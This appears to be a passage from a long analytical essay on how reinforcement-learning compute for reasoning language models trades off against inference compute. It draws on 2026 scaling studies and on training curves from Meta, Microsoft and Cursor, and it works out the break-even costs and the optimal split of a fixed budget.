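The compute their runs needed also grew faster than the length of the attempts. In a standard network, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the compute for a very long attempt grows with the square of its length. When attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took 4 hours on 256 processors. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps and compute per attempt grows with the square of length, total compute grows with the cube of the number of steps. The slope then falls to a third of its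 value at constant length, rather than the half that Ord and Jacob derived.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares RL-trained models that reason at different lengths. In some settings, accuracy levels off or falls as length increases. The most common answer to each problem still becomes more accurate in those settings, but individual answers vary more around it.

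### Does a better recipe steepen the slope?

Epoch AI's newsletter uses Khatri's experiments to dispute Ord's argument. When the experiments compare training recipes, ScaleRL gains more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute. If OpenAI could double o1's RL slope in the same way, from 16.5 to 33 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would slightly exceed the slope of 30 for inference compute. A 60-point gain would then take about 66 times the RL compute instead of thousands of times.

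The argument would remove the whole gap if it carried over to OpenAI's models. But the newsletter's writer notes that Khatri's runs used far less compute than o1 and o3, and uses them only to illustrate how much the algorithm matters.

On an S-curve, the slope in percentage points depends on the ceiling and where the run stops, as well as on B. Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy and follows the ScaleRL curve. Around the midpoint, its accuracy rises at a rate of about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the rate is about 4 points. If the ceiling were 52% instead of 61% and B were the same, the rate at the midpoint would be 24 points. A recipe can therefore look much steeper mainly because its ceiling is higher.

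The GRPO run also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, because too many attempts ran past the length limit. When Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss function in the finished recipe, and held the ceiling fixed in the fit, B rose 14%, from 1.77 to 2.01. The factor of two combines many changes, some of which prevent breakdowns that OpenAI may already have known how to avoid. OpenAI has not said how close its algorithm was to GRPO.

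Most importantly, the experiments don't measure the slope for inference compute. A recipe that makes RL more effective may also produce a model that uses long reasoning better. Both slopes would then rise, and the ratio between them might hardly change. Epoch AI is right that the RL slope isn't fixed, but Khatri's data don't show whether better recipes have closed the gap with inference compute.

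### Straight lines that hide the ceiling

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues tested how well a straight line and an S-curve predict a model's scores later in training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model for 200 steps and fitted both formulas to its scores on several benchmarks. Both fitted about equally well, with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute.

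The researchers did this for two versions of the training set. With 48,000 mathematics problems, the later scores stayed closer to the straight line. With the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, the scores levelled off, and the S-curve predicted them better, even on mathematics benchmarks such as the AIME. This modest change in the data changed which formula predicted better, and the researchers could not have known from the first 200 steps which to choose. Both formulas predicted coding and planning scores less reliably than mathematics scores.

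The 150 additional steps took almost as many GPU-hours as the first 200, so each one took up to a third more, which longer attempts would explain.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which RL changes how often a network picks a strategy that works. Both formulas must fit well over a short enough range, with an error below 1% as long as the probability of picking a working strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. The o1 training panel covers 33 percentage points of accuracy, so its straightness is weak evidence of how near the ceiling was.

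### RL slopes across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same GRPO recipe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In all, they trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure is the failure rate L, or 1 minus accuracy, and they found that it falls as a power of compute:

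log L = −k × log C + E

E sets the starting level, and k measures how quickly the model improves. It rises with the number of parameters N, but ever more slowly:

k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the base models, one of their fits gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. These values imply the following gains:

| Parameters | k | Fall in failures from 10x the compute | Gain starting from 50% accuracy |
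|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | under 1 point |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 5 points |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 10 points |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 12 points |

For each tenfold increase in compute, the largest model gains 12 points, somewhat less than the 16.5 on the o1 training panel. Going from 20% to 80% accuracy means cutting failures by a factor of four, which takes about 190,000 times the compute with k = 0.114. Another of the group's fits gives about 80,000 times. Both are well above Ord's 10,000.

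These figures shouldn't count as confirmation of his rule, because they extend the power law far beyond the range that Tan and colleagues tested and come from an older recipe and a different set of problems. The model could also write at most 4,096 tokens, which left little room for longer reasoning. If part of o1's RL slope came from longer thinking, we would expect a shallower slope under this limit, though the other differences could also explain it.

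A power law of this kind has no ceiling below 100%, which conflicts with Khatri's curves. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes the same disagreement in the wider literature, where some studies report that accuracy levels off and others that loss falls as a power law. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Tan and colleagues also fit an S-shaped curve with a limit for each model size in an appendix, and it matches their data well too.

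A repeat of the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models also fitted the formula, but K_max was 0.089, compared with 0.128 for the corresponding Qwen models. The recipe was the same, so the choice of base model changed the limiting slope by a factor of about 1.4.

The study also provides evidence on overfitting. With total training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times did. If the same limits applied to DeepSeek's run, which made 1.6 passes over its problems, DeepSeek could have trained about 15 times as long without adding new problems, but not 100 times as long.

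Training on mathematics improved the models on other mathematics tests, including the AIME, but barely improved them on coding or science. Some of the larger models got worse on logic puzzles. This supports Ord's suggestion that RL is narrower than pre-training, at least when the training problems all come from one field.

### How pre-training changes the returns to RL

Qwen and Llama differ in more than their pre-training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. To vary pre-training alone, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built small chess-playing models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained the models on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles with a single best solution. They tested 36 combinations of pre-training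 and RL.

Their runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines against the logarithm of RL compute. Models with more pre-training started higher and improved faster. The slope rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Model size had a weaker effect. The relationship did not hold on easy puzzles, which the strong models had nearly saturated.

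Shen and colleagues then checked the result on language. They saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of training on mostly mathematical text, and gave each copy the same RL. Copies with more pre-training again had steeper RL slopes.

So Ord's exchange rate may reflect o1's base model as much as RL. A company that improves its pre-training could get more from each tenfold increase in RL compute without changing its RL recipe. But the benefit grows slowly, because each fixed improvement in the slope takes ten times as many pre-training tokens.

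Shen and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a fixed training budget. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because RL achieves little with a weak model. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Across model sizes, their formula gives a best share of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. If large language models behave similarly, a company that spends only a few percent of its budget on RL has good reason to spend more, but once RL takes up a quarter or a third of the budget, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total. This is close to what Josh You predicted from the o3 chart.

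Inspecting the chess models' reasoning showed that after RL they considered more alternatives at each position and proposed better moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves. This is a small piece of evidence that RL can improve the quality of reasoning without extending its depth, though a model reasoning in chess notation can't do most of what a language model can do with extra tokens.

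### Varying RL and inference compute together

Working out how much inference compute can replace a given amount of RL compute requires measuring how performance improves with each in the same set of models. Jones's experiments with the board game Hex remain the clearest example. He saved copies of his networks throughout training and let a selection of them search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. He had expected search compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, so he was surprised that one could easily replace the other (about 15 times the search for 10 times the training). On reflection, he thought the two differed because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

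Experiments on language models have come closest to this by giving models repeated attempts. In the chess experiments, RL steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model. Cheng and colleagues found that RL often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 below the base model's, especially in mathematics. In such cases, RL mostly helps a model find in one attempt the correct answers it could already find in many, so someone who can reliably check answers could use more attempts instead.

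But the pattern has exceptions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. After RL, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 1,024 times. This supports Epoch AI's point that for some tasks no practical amount of inference can replace RL. However, the extra inference here consisted of more attempts, and longer thinking might have given a different result.

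When longer attempts made each RL step require too much compute, Zhang and colleagues turned to inference. Their system runs up to 16 separate threads on each problem. In each thread, the model writes a program, checks it and revises it up to 16 times. The system uses an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, on the order of 100 times as many as a single attempt. Its final answer is correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts is. They also trained the model on this procedure with RL, so the gain isn't purely from inference.

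Outside reasoning models, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares RL training with extra inference compute for an image generator. Generating 16 images and picking the best gives most of the improvement that RL does, but takes 16.4 times as much compute per request as generating one image with the RL-trained model. If the RL takes 2,000 GPU-hours, it saves compute overall after about 267,000 requests. A newer training method lowers that threshold to about 36,000 requests without changing the compute used for sampling.

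Among studies of reasoning language models, *TMAS* (2026) has the design closest to Jones's. It tests a 4-billion-parameter model at several points in RL training, from no additional RL up to step 190, with 20 rounds of inference at each point. With such a grid, one could estimate both slopes from one model and one set of problems. But the extra inference compute goes to rounds of work by several cooperating copies of the model, whereas o1 thinks in one continuous stretch. The starting model was also already a reasoning model, so the comparison leaves out the stage at which a model first learns to use long thinking.

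## RL training curves that companies published after o1

Companies run RL at a much larger scale than most controlled experiments, and several of them published training curves in 2026. Testing Ord's reading would require a curve with RL compute on the horizontal axis, a fixed thinking length and the same base model throughout. None of the published curves has all three, but some are still relevant to parts of his argument.

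Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei* that performance rises log-linearly with training time on a wide variety of RL tasks, not only mathematics contests, and that pre-training had scaled in the same way. He gave no slope, and Patel had just remarked that no scaling law for RL was publicly known. Without a slope, a log-linear trend is little evidence of how much performance improves with added RL compute. The RL panel for o1 was also log-linear, and Ord complains that its line was shallow.

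Amodei's remarks count more against Ord's claim that RL improves only the tasks a developer picks. Amodei compares early RL on mathematics contests to GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of fiction. Models began to generalise broadly with GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web, and he expects RL to generalise broadly too as companies add more kinds of tasks.

### Muse Spark and the penalty on long thinking

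Meta released the reasoning model Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots the model's performance against the number of RL training steps. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both rise log-linearly. Accuracy also rises smoothly on a set of tasks that the model never saw in training.

In some of the controlled experiments, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@16 flat, which suggests that it only made existing abilities more reliable. Meta takes its own result as a sign that RL improved reliability without narrowing the range of solutions the model can find. But Meta's pass@16 line covers only training problems, and a model may solve more of those just because it has practised them. The straight lines are also weak evidence about the ceiling, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* treats Meta's log-linear law as a first approximation to an S-curve.

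Converting steps to compute requires knowing how long the attempts were. The slope against compute is shallower than the plot suggests if attempts lengthen during training, and steeper if they shorten. For example, it is a third steeper if length is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the step number. Muse Spark's attempts lengthened in some periods and shortened in others.

Meta's RL training rewards correct answers and penalizes thinking time. Meta reports that on some benchmarks, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. It then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its solutions again and reached higher scores.

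A formula in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, helps explain how a penalty can have this effect. For most of its training, Microsoft subtracted

0.25 × (share of attempts that solve the problem) × (length of the attempt / maximum length)

from each attempt's reward. With a maximum of 64,000 tokens, and 1 as the reward for a correct answer, the net rewards are:

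| How often the model solves the problem | Correct answer in 8,000 tokens | Correct answer in 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of attempts | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| 80% of attempts | 0.975 | 0.900 |

On a hard problem, length matters little compared with getting the answer right. Once the model usually succeeds, length accounts for more of the difference in reward between attempts, so training reinforces the shorter ones. After the model has cut most of the unnecessary reasoning, it can gain more by solving harder problems, which may require longer reasoning. Meta's penalty may work differently, but even a penalty that ignored difficulty would tend to shorten reasoning once the model could succeed without the extra thinking, because the added length would be penalized without making the answer much more likely to be right.

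During the compression phase, more RL compute reduced the inference compute needed per problem. Ord already allows for such savings, and his comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 rely on them. But those models may also differ in base model, data and price. Muse Spark's reasoning became shorter during RL, so the saving can be seen without comparing two products. It reduces the compute needed for every later query, which is the opposite of the burden Ord describes.

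It is less clear how far this effect extends. Some of the tokens may have been padding from the first phase of training, and a model can remove padding only once. The last phase also fits Ord's view, since Muse Spark reached its best scores after its solutions had grown longer again. But if those solutions use no more tokens than the ones from before compression, the extra accuracy required no extra inference compute per answer.

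The released model does seem to use relatively few tokens. The blog monkfrom.earth reports that Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million. But both of those models scored higher and have different base models, so the penalty may explain only part of the difference. At a much smaller scale, *LACONIC* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Average length quickly fell below each budget, and the method matched or beat other ways of controlling length while using fewer tokens.

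### What changed during Microsoft's long run

Microsoft AI describes log-linear improvement over many thousands of RL steps. Its main plots show pass@1 on the 2025 AIME and on a hard set of competitive programming problems during a run focused on science and mathematics. Another plot shows SWE-bench Verified scores during a separate run on coding tasks. The finished model scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, but it had more training than the AIME curve covers. Microsoft trained three specialist models, merged them by training one model on their outputs, and gave the merged model a final short round of RL.

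A more detailed version of the AIME plot marks the changes Microsoft made during training. Microsoft doubled the maximum length of an attempt four times, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. At o1's inference slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, 16 times as much thinking would add 36 points, more than the 33 points o1 gained across its whole RL panel. That estimate is high, since most attempts don't reach the limit and an early model would have made poor use of the extra tokens. Microsoft also removed the length penalty when it raised the limit to 128,000, so the last stretch of training encouraged longer thinking in two ways.

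The base model changed too. When a run collapsed or a better base model became available, Microsoft trained a base model to imitate about a million successful attempts from the RL run, then continued RL from there. This procedure, which Microsoft calls self-distillation, let a new base model start with most of what the old one had learned. The curve therefore combines results from several models. A better base model can raise the whole curve, and Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training also makes it steeper. The imitation training also took compute that a count of RL steps leaves out.

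The RL steps also used different amounts of compute. If the average attempt lengthened as much as the limit did, a late attempt took at least 16 times the compute of an early one. Microsoft also generated 16 attempts at each problem before deciding whether to continue to 128. It dropped the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the first attempts succeeded, and later dropped any whose full success rate fell outside 10% to 80%. Within that range, each pass-or-fail result carries at least 0.47 bits of information, so the filter avoids the information loss caused by near-certain success. But if the supply of hard problems does not keep up as the model improves, the filter discards a growing number of attempts.

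The samples of reasoning in Microsoft's report suggest that the model improved in more than the length of its thinking. One AIME problem requires the sum of three values of k. A weak version of the model guessed at the relevant points, settled on 40, 152 and 512, and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates, rejected one that failed a condition in the problem, and correctly answered 240. On another problem, the weak version assumed that cubing never maps two different remainders to the same one, which was false in that case, while the strong version worked out which remainders were possible. More tokens might have let the weak version check its guesses, but the strong version also chose better methods. Some of that improvement may be due to the newer base models.

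Microsoft's curve shows that a company can keep a reasoning model improving through a very long RL run. It doesn't show how quickly performance improves with RL compute, or how much it would have improved with the original base model and an 8,000-token limit.

### A slope from Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closest to providing the missing comparison. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pre-trained model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 on three benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's engineers, Terminal-Bench tests how well models work on the command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests how well they fix software in several programming languages.

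A factor of 20 is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so if it refers to compute, the slopes are:

| Benchmark | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Points per tenfold increase in RL | Log-odds per tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 38.0% | 44.2% | 4.8 | 0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0% | 47.9% | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9% | 65.9% | 6.9 | 0.29 |

o1's RL panel gave 16.5 points and 0.69 log-odds. All the Composer scores are from the middle of the scale, so the upper limit on accuracy can't explain the difference. On its face, this is a worse return on RL than the one that worried Ord.

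The slopes may be even lower, because the sources disagree about what grew by a factor of 20. TestingCatalog (2026) describes it as the number of RL steps. Composer 1.5 also introduced thinking tokens, which would have made each step use more compute. If attempts became three times as long, RL compute grew 60-fold and the slopes fall to between 3.5 and 5.1 points. Some of the gain would then also come from the extra thinking.

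None of this shows how much extra thinking would match a given increase in RL, however. Nobody has published the slope for longer thinking on the same model and benchmarks, and it could be just as shallow. Real programming tasks also require skills that a mathematics exam doesn't test, such as finding the right file in a large codebase. Cursor wanted its assistant to be quick and pleasant as well as accurate, so some of its RL may have gone into qualities that these benchmarks don't measure.

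The 20-fold increase would be hard to repeat. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor had already spent more compute on post-training than was used to pre-train the model. For Composer 2, Cursor switched to a stronger base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code and then applied RL. In Cursor's own tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, a gain four times as large as the one from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 gained 8.6 points over Kimi K2.5, slightly less than Composer 1.5 had gained over Composer 1. Without the compute for each stage, these gains can't show how scores rise with compute, but they are a reason not to assume that Cursor's RL always adds 5 to 7 points.

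Cursor also has better evidence than Meta that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. During Composer 2's RL run, average performance and the best result from several attempts both rose on held-out tasks. The model never trained on the same prompt twice, so repeated practice on the same prompts can't explain the result.

Like Meta, Cursor penalises length, but its penalty rises more and more slowly as an attempt goes on. The formula is

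penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curvature. With k = 1 and q = ½, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first 3 units of effort cost as much as the next 5, and as much again as the 7 after that. The model thus has a strong reason to be brief on easy requests and a weaker one to cut short a long job. One habit it learned was to make several tool calls at once.

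Chinese companies' reports illustrate why slopes like Cursor's are rare. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which covers a model that operates computers, plots scores for successive versions, but its developers updated the training examples and RL tasks between runs and also enlarged the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields with RL, then combining them into one model. An RL curve for the mathematics expert would leave out the other experts and the compute used to combine them.

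### Was OpenAI's early recipe typical?

Epoch AI argues in its February 2026 newsletter that o1's RL training was not efficient, because RL was such a small part of training costs that OpenAI could simply use more of it rather than economise. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that o3 came out only four months after o1 with ten times the training compute. The newsletter's writer thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since then, largely because companies have better and more varied tasks to train on.

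Later reports support the point about tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the gains to better data and training environments. Microsoft assembled more than 5 million problems for its science and mathematics run, about 24 times the roughly 208,000 implied by DeepSeek-R1's figures. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. Because the model came to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

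The basic algorithm has changed less. DeepSeek-V4's experts still use GRPO, and Microsoft made two adjustments to it, mainly to keep long runs stable. Much of the companies' improvement seems to have come from changes to the training problems instead, which the Khatri experiments kept the same. This somewhat weakens Epoch AI's use of those experiments, where a better algorithm and settings produced the steeper curve.

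A small change to GRPO could matter for Ord's argument. The original version averages each attempt's update over its tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 1,000, so training does less to discourage long failures. Cursor removed this averaging because it biases length, and Microsoft also weights every token equally. Some of the growth in length during earlier GRPO runs may therefore have come from the algorithm rather than a need for longer reasoning. Such growth would have increased the compute used per step and flattened the training curves when plotted against compute. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1's training had a similar bias.

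Cursor's training method for Composer 2.5 also addresses the shortage of feedback that Ord describes. A single faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so the model learns little from it. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's predictions. It then trains the model to make similar predictions without the hint. The model therefore gets feedback on particular tokens as well as a reward for the whole attempt.

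Epoch AI is probably right that o1's recipe was less efficient than those of 2026. That doesn't show that the slope has become steeper, because better tasks might only shift the line to the left. The improvements that DeepSeek and Cursor report between versions are consistent with either change. To tell them apart, a company would have to train the same base model separately on its old and new tasks, at several levels of RL compute.

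## Gains per tenfold increase and gains per dollar

The cost of a tenfold increase in compute depends on how much the developer was already spending. If RL has half the slope of inference on OpenAI's charts, a tenfold increase in RL compute gains about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. RL can still be the better purchase, because ten times a small RL budget can cost far less than three times a large inference bill.

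### Tenfold increases from a small base

Ord sets the cost of pre-training at 1 unit and supposes that RL brought o1's total training cost to 1.01. Using ten times as much RL for o3 would then bring the total to 1.1, a 9% increase. By his rule, getting the same gain in accuracy from inference instead would take about 3 times as many thinking tokens, which would roughly triple the cost of running the model. He concludes that RL was very good value for a company that deploys its models as widely as OpenAI does.

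The 1% is only an illustration, and outside estimates of the share vary widely. Josh You's 2025 article for Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's RL cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as pre-training its base model. The article puts the share below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both of those models also trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they may have needed less RL. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

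If RL costs r units for every unit of pre-training, ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). The discount disappears quickly as r grows:

| RL spending before the increase | Added cost, in units of pre-training | Total training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 10% of pre-training | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| equal to pre-training | 9 | 5.5 |
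| 10 times pre-training | 90 | 9.2 |

Each row represents the same gain of about 15 points in accuracy, if the line stays straight over that range. Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had increased RL compute about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling their training costs. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, another increase of that size would multiply total training costs by 500,000, which he rounds up to 1,000,000.

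### When ten times the RL is cheaper than three times the thinking

Ord's numbers also give a break-even point. Let R be the amount a developer has spent on RL, and I the cost of running the model over its whole life at the present length of thinking. Ten times the RL costs a further 9R, once. The same gain from thinking takes √10, or 3.16, times as many tokens, which adds 2.16 × I. RL is the cheaper route when

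2.16 × I > 9R, or I > 4.2R.

DeepSeek-R1's RL training cost about $1 million, so a tenfold increase would cost another $9 million. That would be cheaper than getting the same gain from more inference compute if DeepSeek expected to spend more than $4.2 million on running the model.

Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on deploying their models than they did on training them, so I, a model's lifetime inference cost, is probably at least 1 unit of pre-training. If I is exactly 1, longer thinking costs 2.16 units. Increasing RL tenfold costs 0.09 units if RL starts at 1% of the pre-training cost, which is 1/24 as much as longer thinking, and 0.9 units if it starts at 10%. If RL already costs as much as pre-training, the tenfold increase costs 9 units, and longer thinking is cheaper unless I is more than 4.2.

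The threshold rises with the size of the step. For an increase of m times in RL, the comparison is between (m − 1)R and (√m − 1)I, which simplifies to

I > (√m + 1)R.

For a very small increase, scaling RL is cheaper than scaling inference whenever inference spending is more than twice RL spending. For a 100-fold increase in RL, inference spending must be more than 11 times RL spending, and for the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's headline, more than 101 times. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training and inference costs the same as pre-training, 10,000 times the RL would cost about 100 times as much as pre-training, and 100 times the inference would add 99 times. Neither is a realistic purchase, but they cost about the same, even though the exchange rate makes RL look much worse.

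Misreading OpenAI's charts would not move these thresholds much. If the thinking line is 1.5 times as steep as the RL line, the threshold for a tenfold step falls from 4.2 to 2.5, and if it is 2.2 times as steep, the threshold rises to 4.9. The length of the answers matters more. If ten times the RL gives the expected gain but also doubles the number of tokens per answer, the developer pays 9R plus another I, and the threshold rises to 7.7. If answers become 3.16 times as long, RL is never the cheaper option, because the developer pays for the RL as well as all the extra thinking it was supposed to replace. Halving the length would lower the threshold to 3.4. So penalizing long answers, as Meta and Cursor do, improves the return on RL even if accuracy rises no faster.

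In the online discussion of his essay, Ord pointed out that inference costs grow with how long a model stays in service, how many users it has and how much each of them uses it. The cost of RL depends on none of these. A popular assistant can therefore be far above the break-even point while a specialist model with the same slopes is below it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends spending on inference when there are few queries and each one matters a lot.

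### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer doesn't have to choose only one. With logarithmic returns to both, and Ord's slopes rounded to 15 and 30 points,

accuracy = a + 15 × log₁₀(R) + 30 × log₁₀(I), where R + I = B

and B is the whole budget. The gain from one more dollar is proportional to 15/R if it goes to RL and to 30/I if it goes to thinking. As long as these differ, moving a dollar from the lower to the higher raises accuracy. They are equal when I = 2R, so the best split is one third for RL and two thirds for inference. B has dropped out, which means the split is the same for $3 million as for $3 billion.

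The number of queries also drops out, because if N queries share the inference budget I, each gets I/N, and log(I/N) is log(I) minus the constant log(N). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that N also drops out of a model in which the effects of training and inference multiply. Its advice about rare, important queries is consistent with this result if that advice concerns a model whose training the developer has already paid for. With few queries, the developer spends little on inference compared with what it already spent on training, and is below the break-even point.

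A moderately wrong split costs little:

| Share of the budget spent on RL | Accuracy lost compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 points |
| 10% | 4 points |
| 20% | 1 point |
| 33% | none |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 80% | 10 points |

This makes the result useful even though the slopes are uncertain. The best share for RL is 35% with Ord's unrounded reading of the first o1 panel, 16.5 points. It is 23% with 9 points, the figure that would follow if o1's thinking had grown threefold during training. A company that chose a third would do well in either case. The 1% row shows why the early increases in RL gained so much per dollar.

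Ord reached a different answer in the online discussion. He wrote that a simple calculation suggests one order of magnitude of RL for every two of inference, for example 100 times the RL with 10,000 times the inference, so RL could easily become an ever-smaller fraction of compute. He didn't show the calculation, and this ratio does not follow from logarithmic returns. If the starting point is the best split, with 1 unit on RL and 2 on inference, then ten times the RL and 100 times the inference would cost 210 units and gain 75 points, with RL down to 5% of the budget. Keeping the original split would multiply both by 70 for the same 210 units and gain 83 points. Because the slope for inference is twice as steep, the best split spends twice as much on inference as on RL at any budget, and the ratio does not need to grow. With that split, RL also contributes a third of the gain from a larger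 budget, compared with Ord's figure of 20%.

He added that the continuing cost of inference complicates the calculation. That is true for a company that cannot predict how many users it will have, but more users are a reason to spend more on RL as well as on inference.

Under other assumptions about returns, training's best share of the budget can keep growing, contrary to what Ord expected. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) works out the best split for a simple linear model that learns from training samples and then makes repeated attempts at each problem. Under one of its approximations, the value of further training falls with the square of training spending, and the value of further attempts falls with a higher power of inference spending. If that power is 3, the best training budget grows 1,000-fold while the inference budget grows 100-fold. The model isn't a language model and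 its training isn't RL, but the result illustrates that a constant split comes from assuming logarithmic returns.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* also covers the case in which training makes each further attempt more effective. Training is then worth more than the simple rule implies until that effect wears off. Ord describes such an effect when he says that RL teaches a model to use long reasoning productively. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL adds 15 points at a short length of thinking and also raises the gain from each tenfold increase in thinking by 5 points. At ten times that length, a tenfold increase in RL adds 20 points. If a tenfold increase in thinking still adds 30, the best share for RL rises from 33% to 40%.

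### What the one-third rule leaves out

The biggest omission is pre-training. A developer has to divide its money among at least pre-training, RL and inference, and the base model affects both where RL starts and how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the best RL share for pass@1 rose with the training budget, to between a quarter and a third in the larger cases. For pass@16, more pre-training was often the better use of the budget, so the best split should depend on whether a customer can check 16 answers and keep the right one or sees only one answer. Shen and colleagues measured compute in operations, and they warn that the same number of operations can take different amounts of time in pre-training and RL. RL generates text token by token, which leaves chips idle more often, so its share of the cost is likely to be higher than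 its share of the operations.

The logarithmic formula also fails at the bottom of the range, where it treats the first dollar spent on RL as worth more than any later one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner that makes a series of decisions and gets a reward only if every one is right. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each right, it earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts. At 80% per decision the figure is 26%, and at 95% it is 74%. Because rewards are rare at first, the learner barely improves early in RL, then improves quickly. Training on worked examples beforehand shortens this slow early period.

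Patel and colleagues then looked for the best division of compute among pre-training, worked examples and RL. RL's best share is larger when the worked examples contain more errors. As the total budget grows, that share does not move steadily in one direction, whereas in the chess experiments it rose. Both studies use systems far simpler than a commercial language model, and their disagreement is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend in RL's share to budgets a million times larger.

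Doubling the budget at the best split should add 13.5 points, but a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5. A company with such a model would move to harder tasks, where both slopes may be different.

Some skills are also available only through RL. A commenter in the discussion with Ord argued that even if a pure trade-off gave RL 5% of a very large training budget, companies might still give it 70%, because their models need skills in particular kinds of work that ordinary text doesn't teach. The commenter also expected natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations. The percentages are invented, but the objection is sound because the one-third rule assumes that enough inference compute can always replace RL.

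Experiments add to the cost of RL. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If all of this other spending had to grow in proportion to the final RL run, the break-even point would rise from 4.2 times the cost of the run to between 18 and 43 times. This is a worst case, since many experiments are not about RL and some find ways to make the next run cheaper. You (2025) raised the same worry, writing that companies might need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work.

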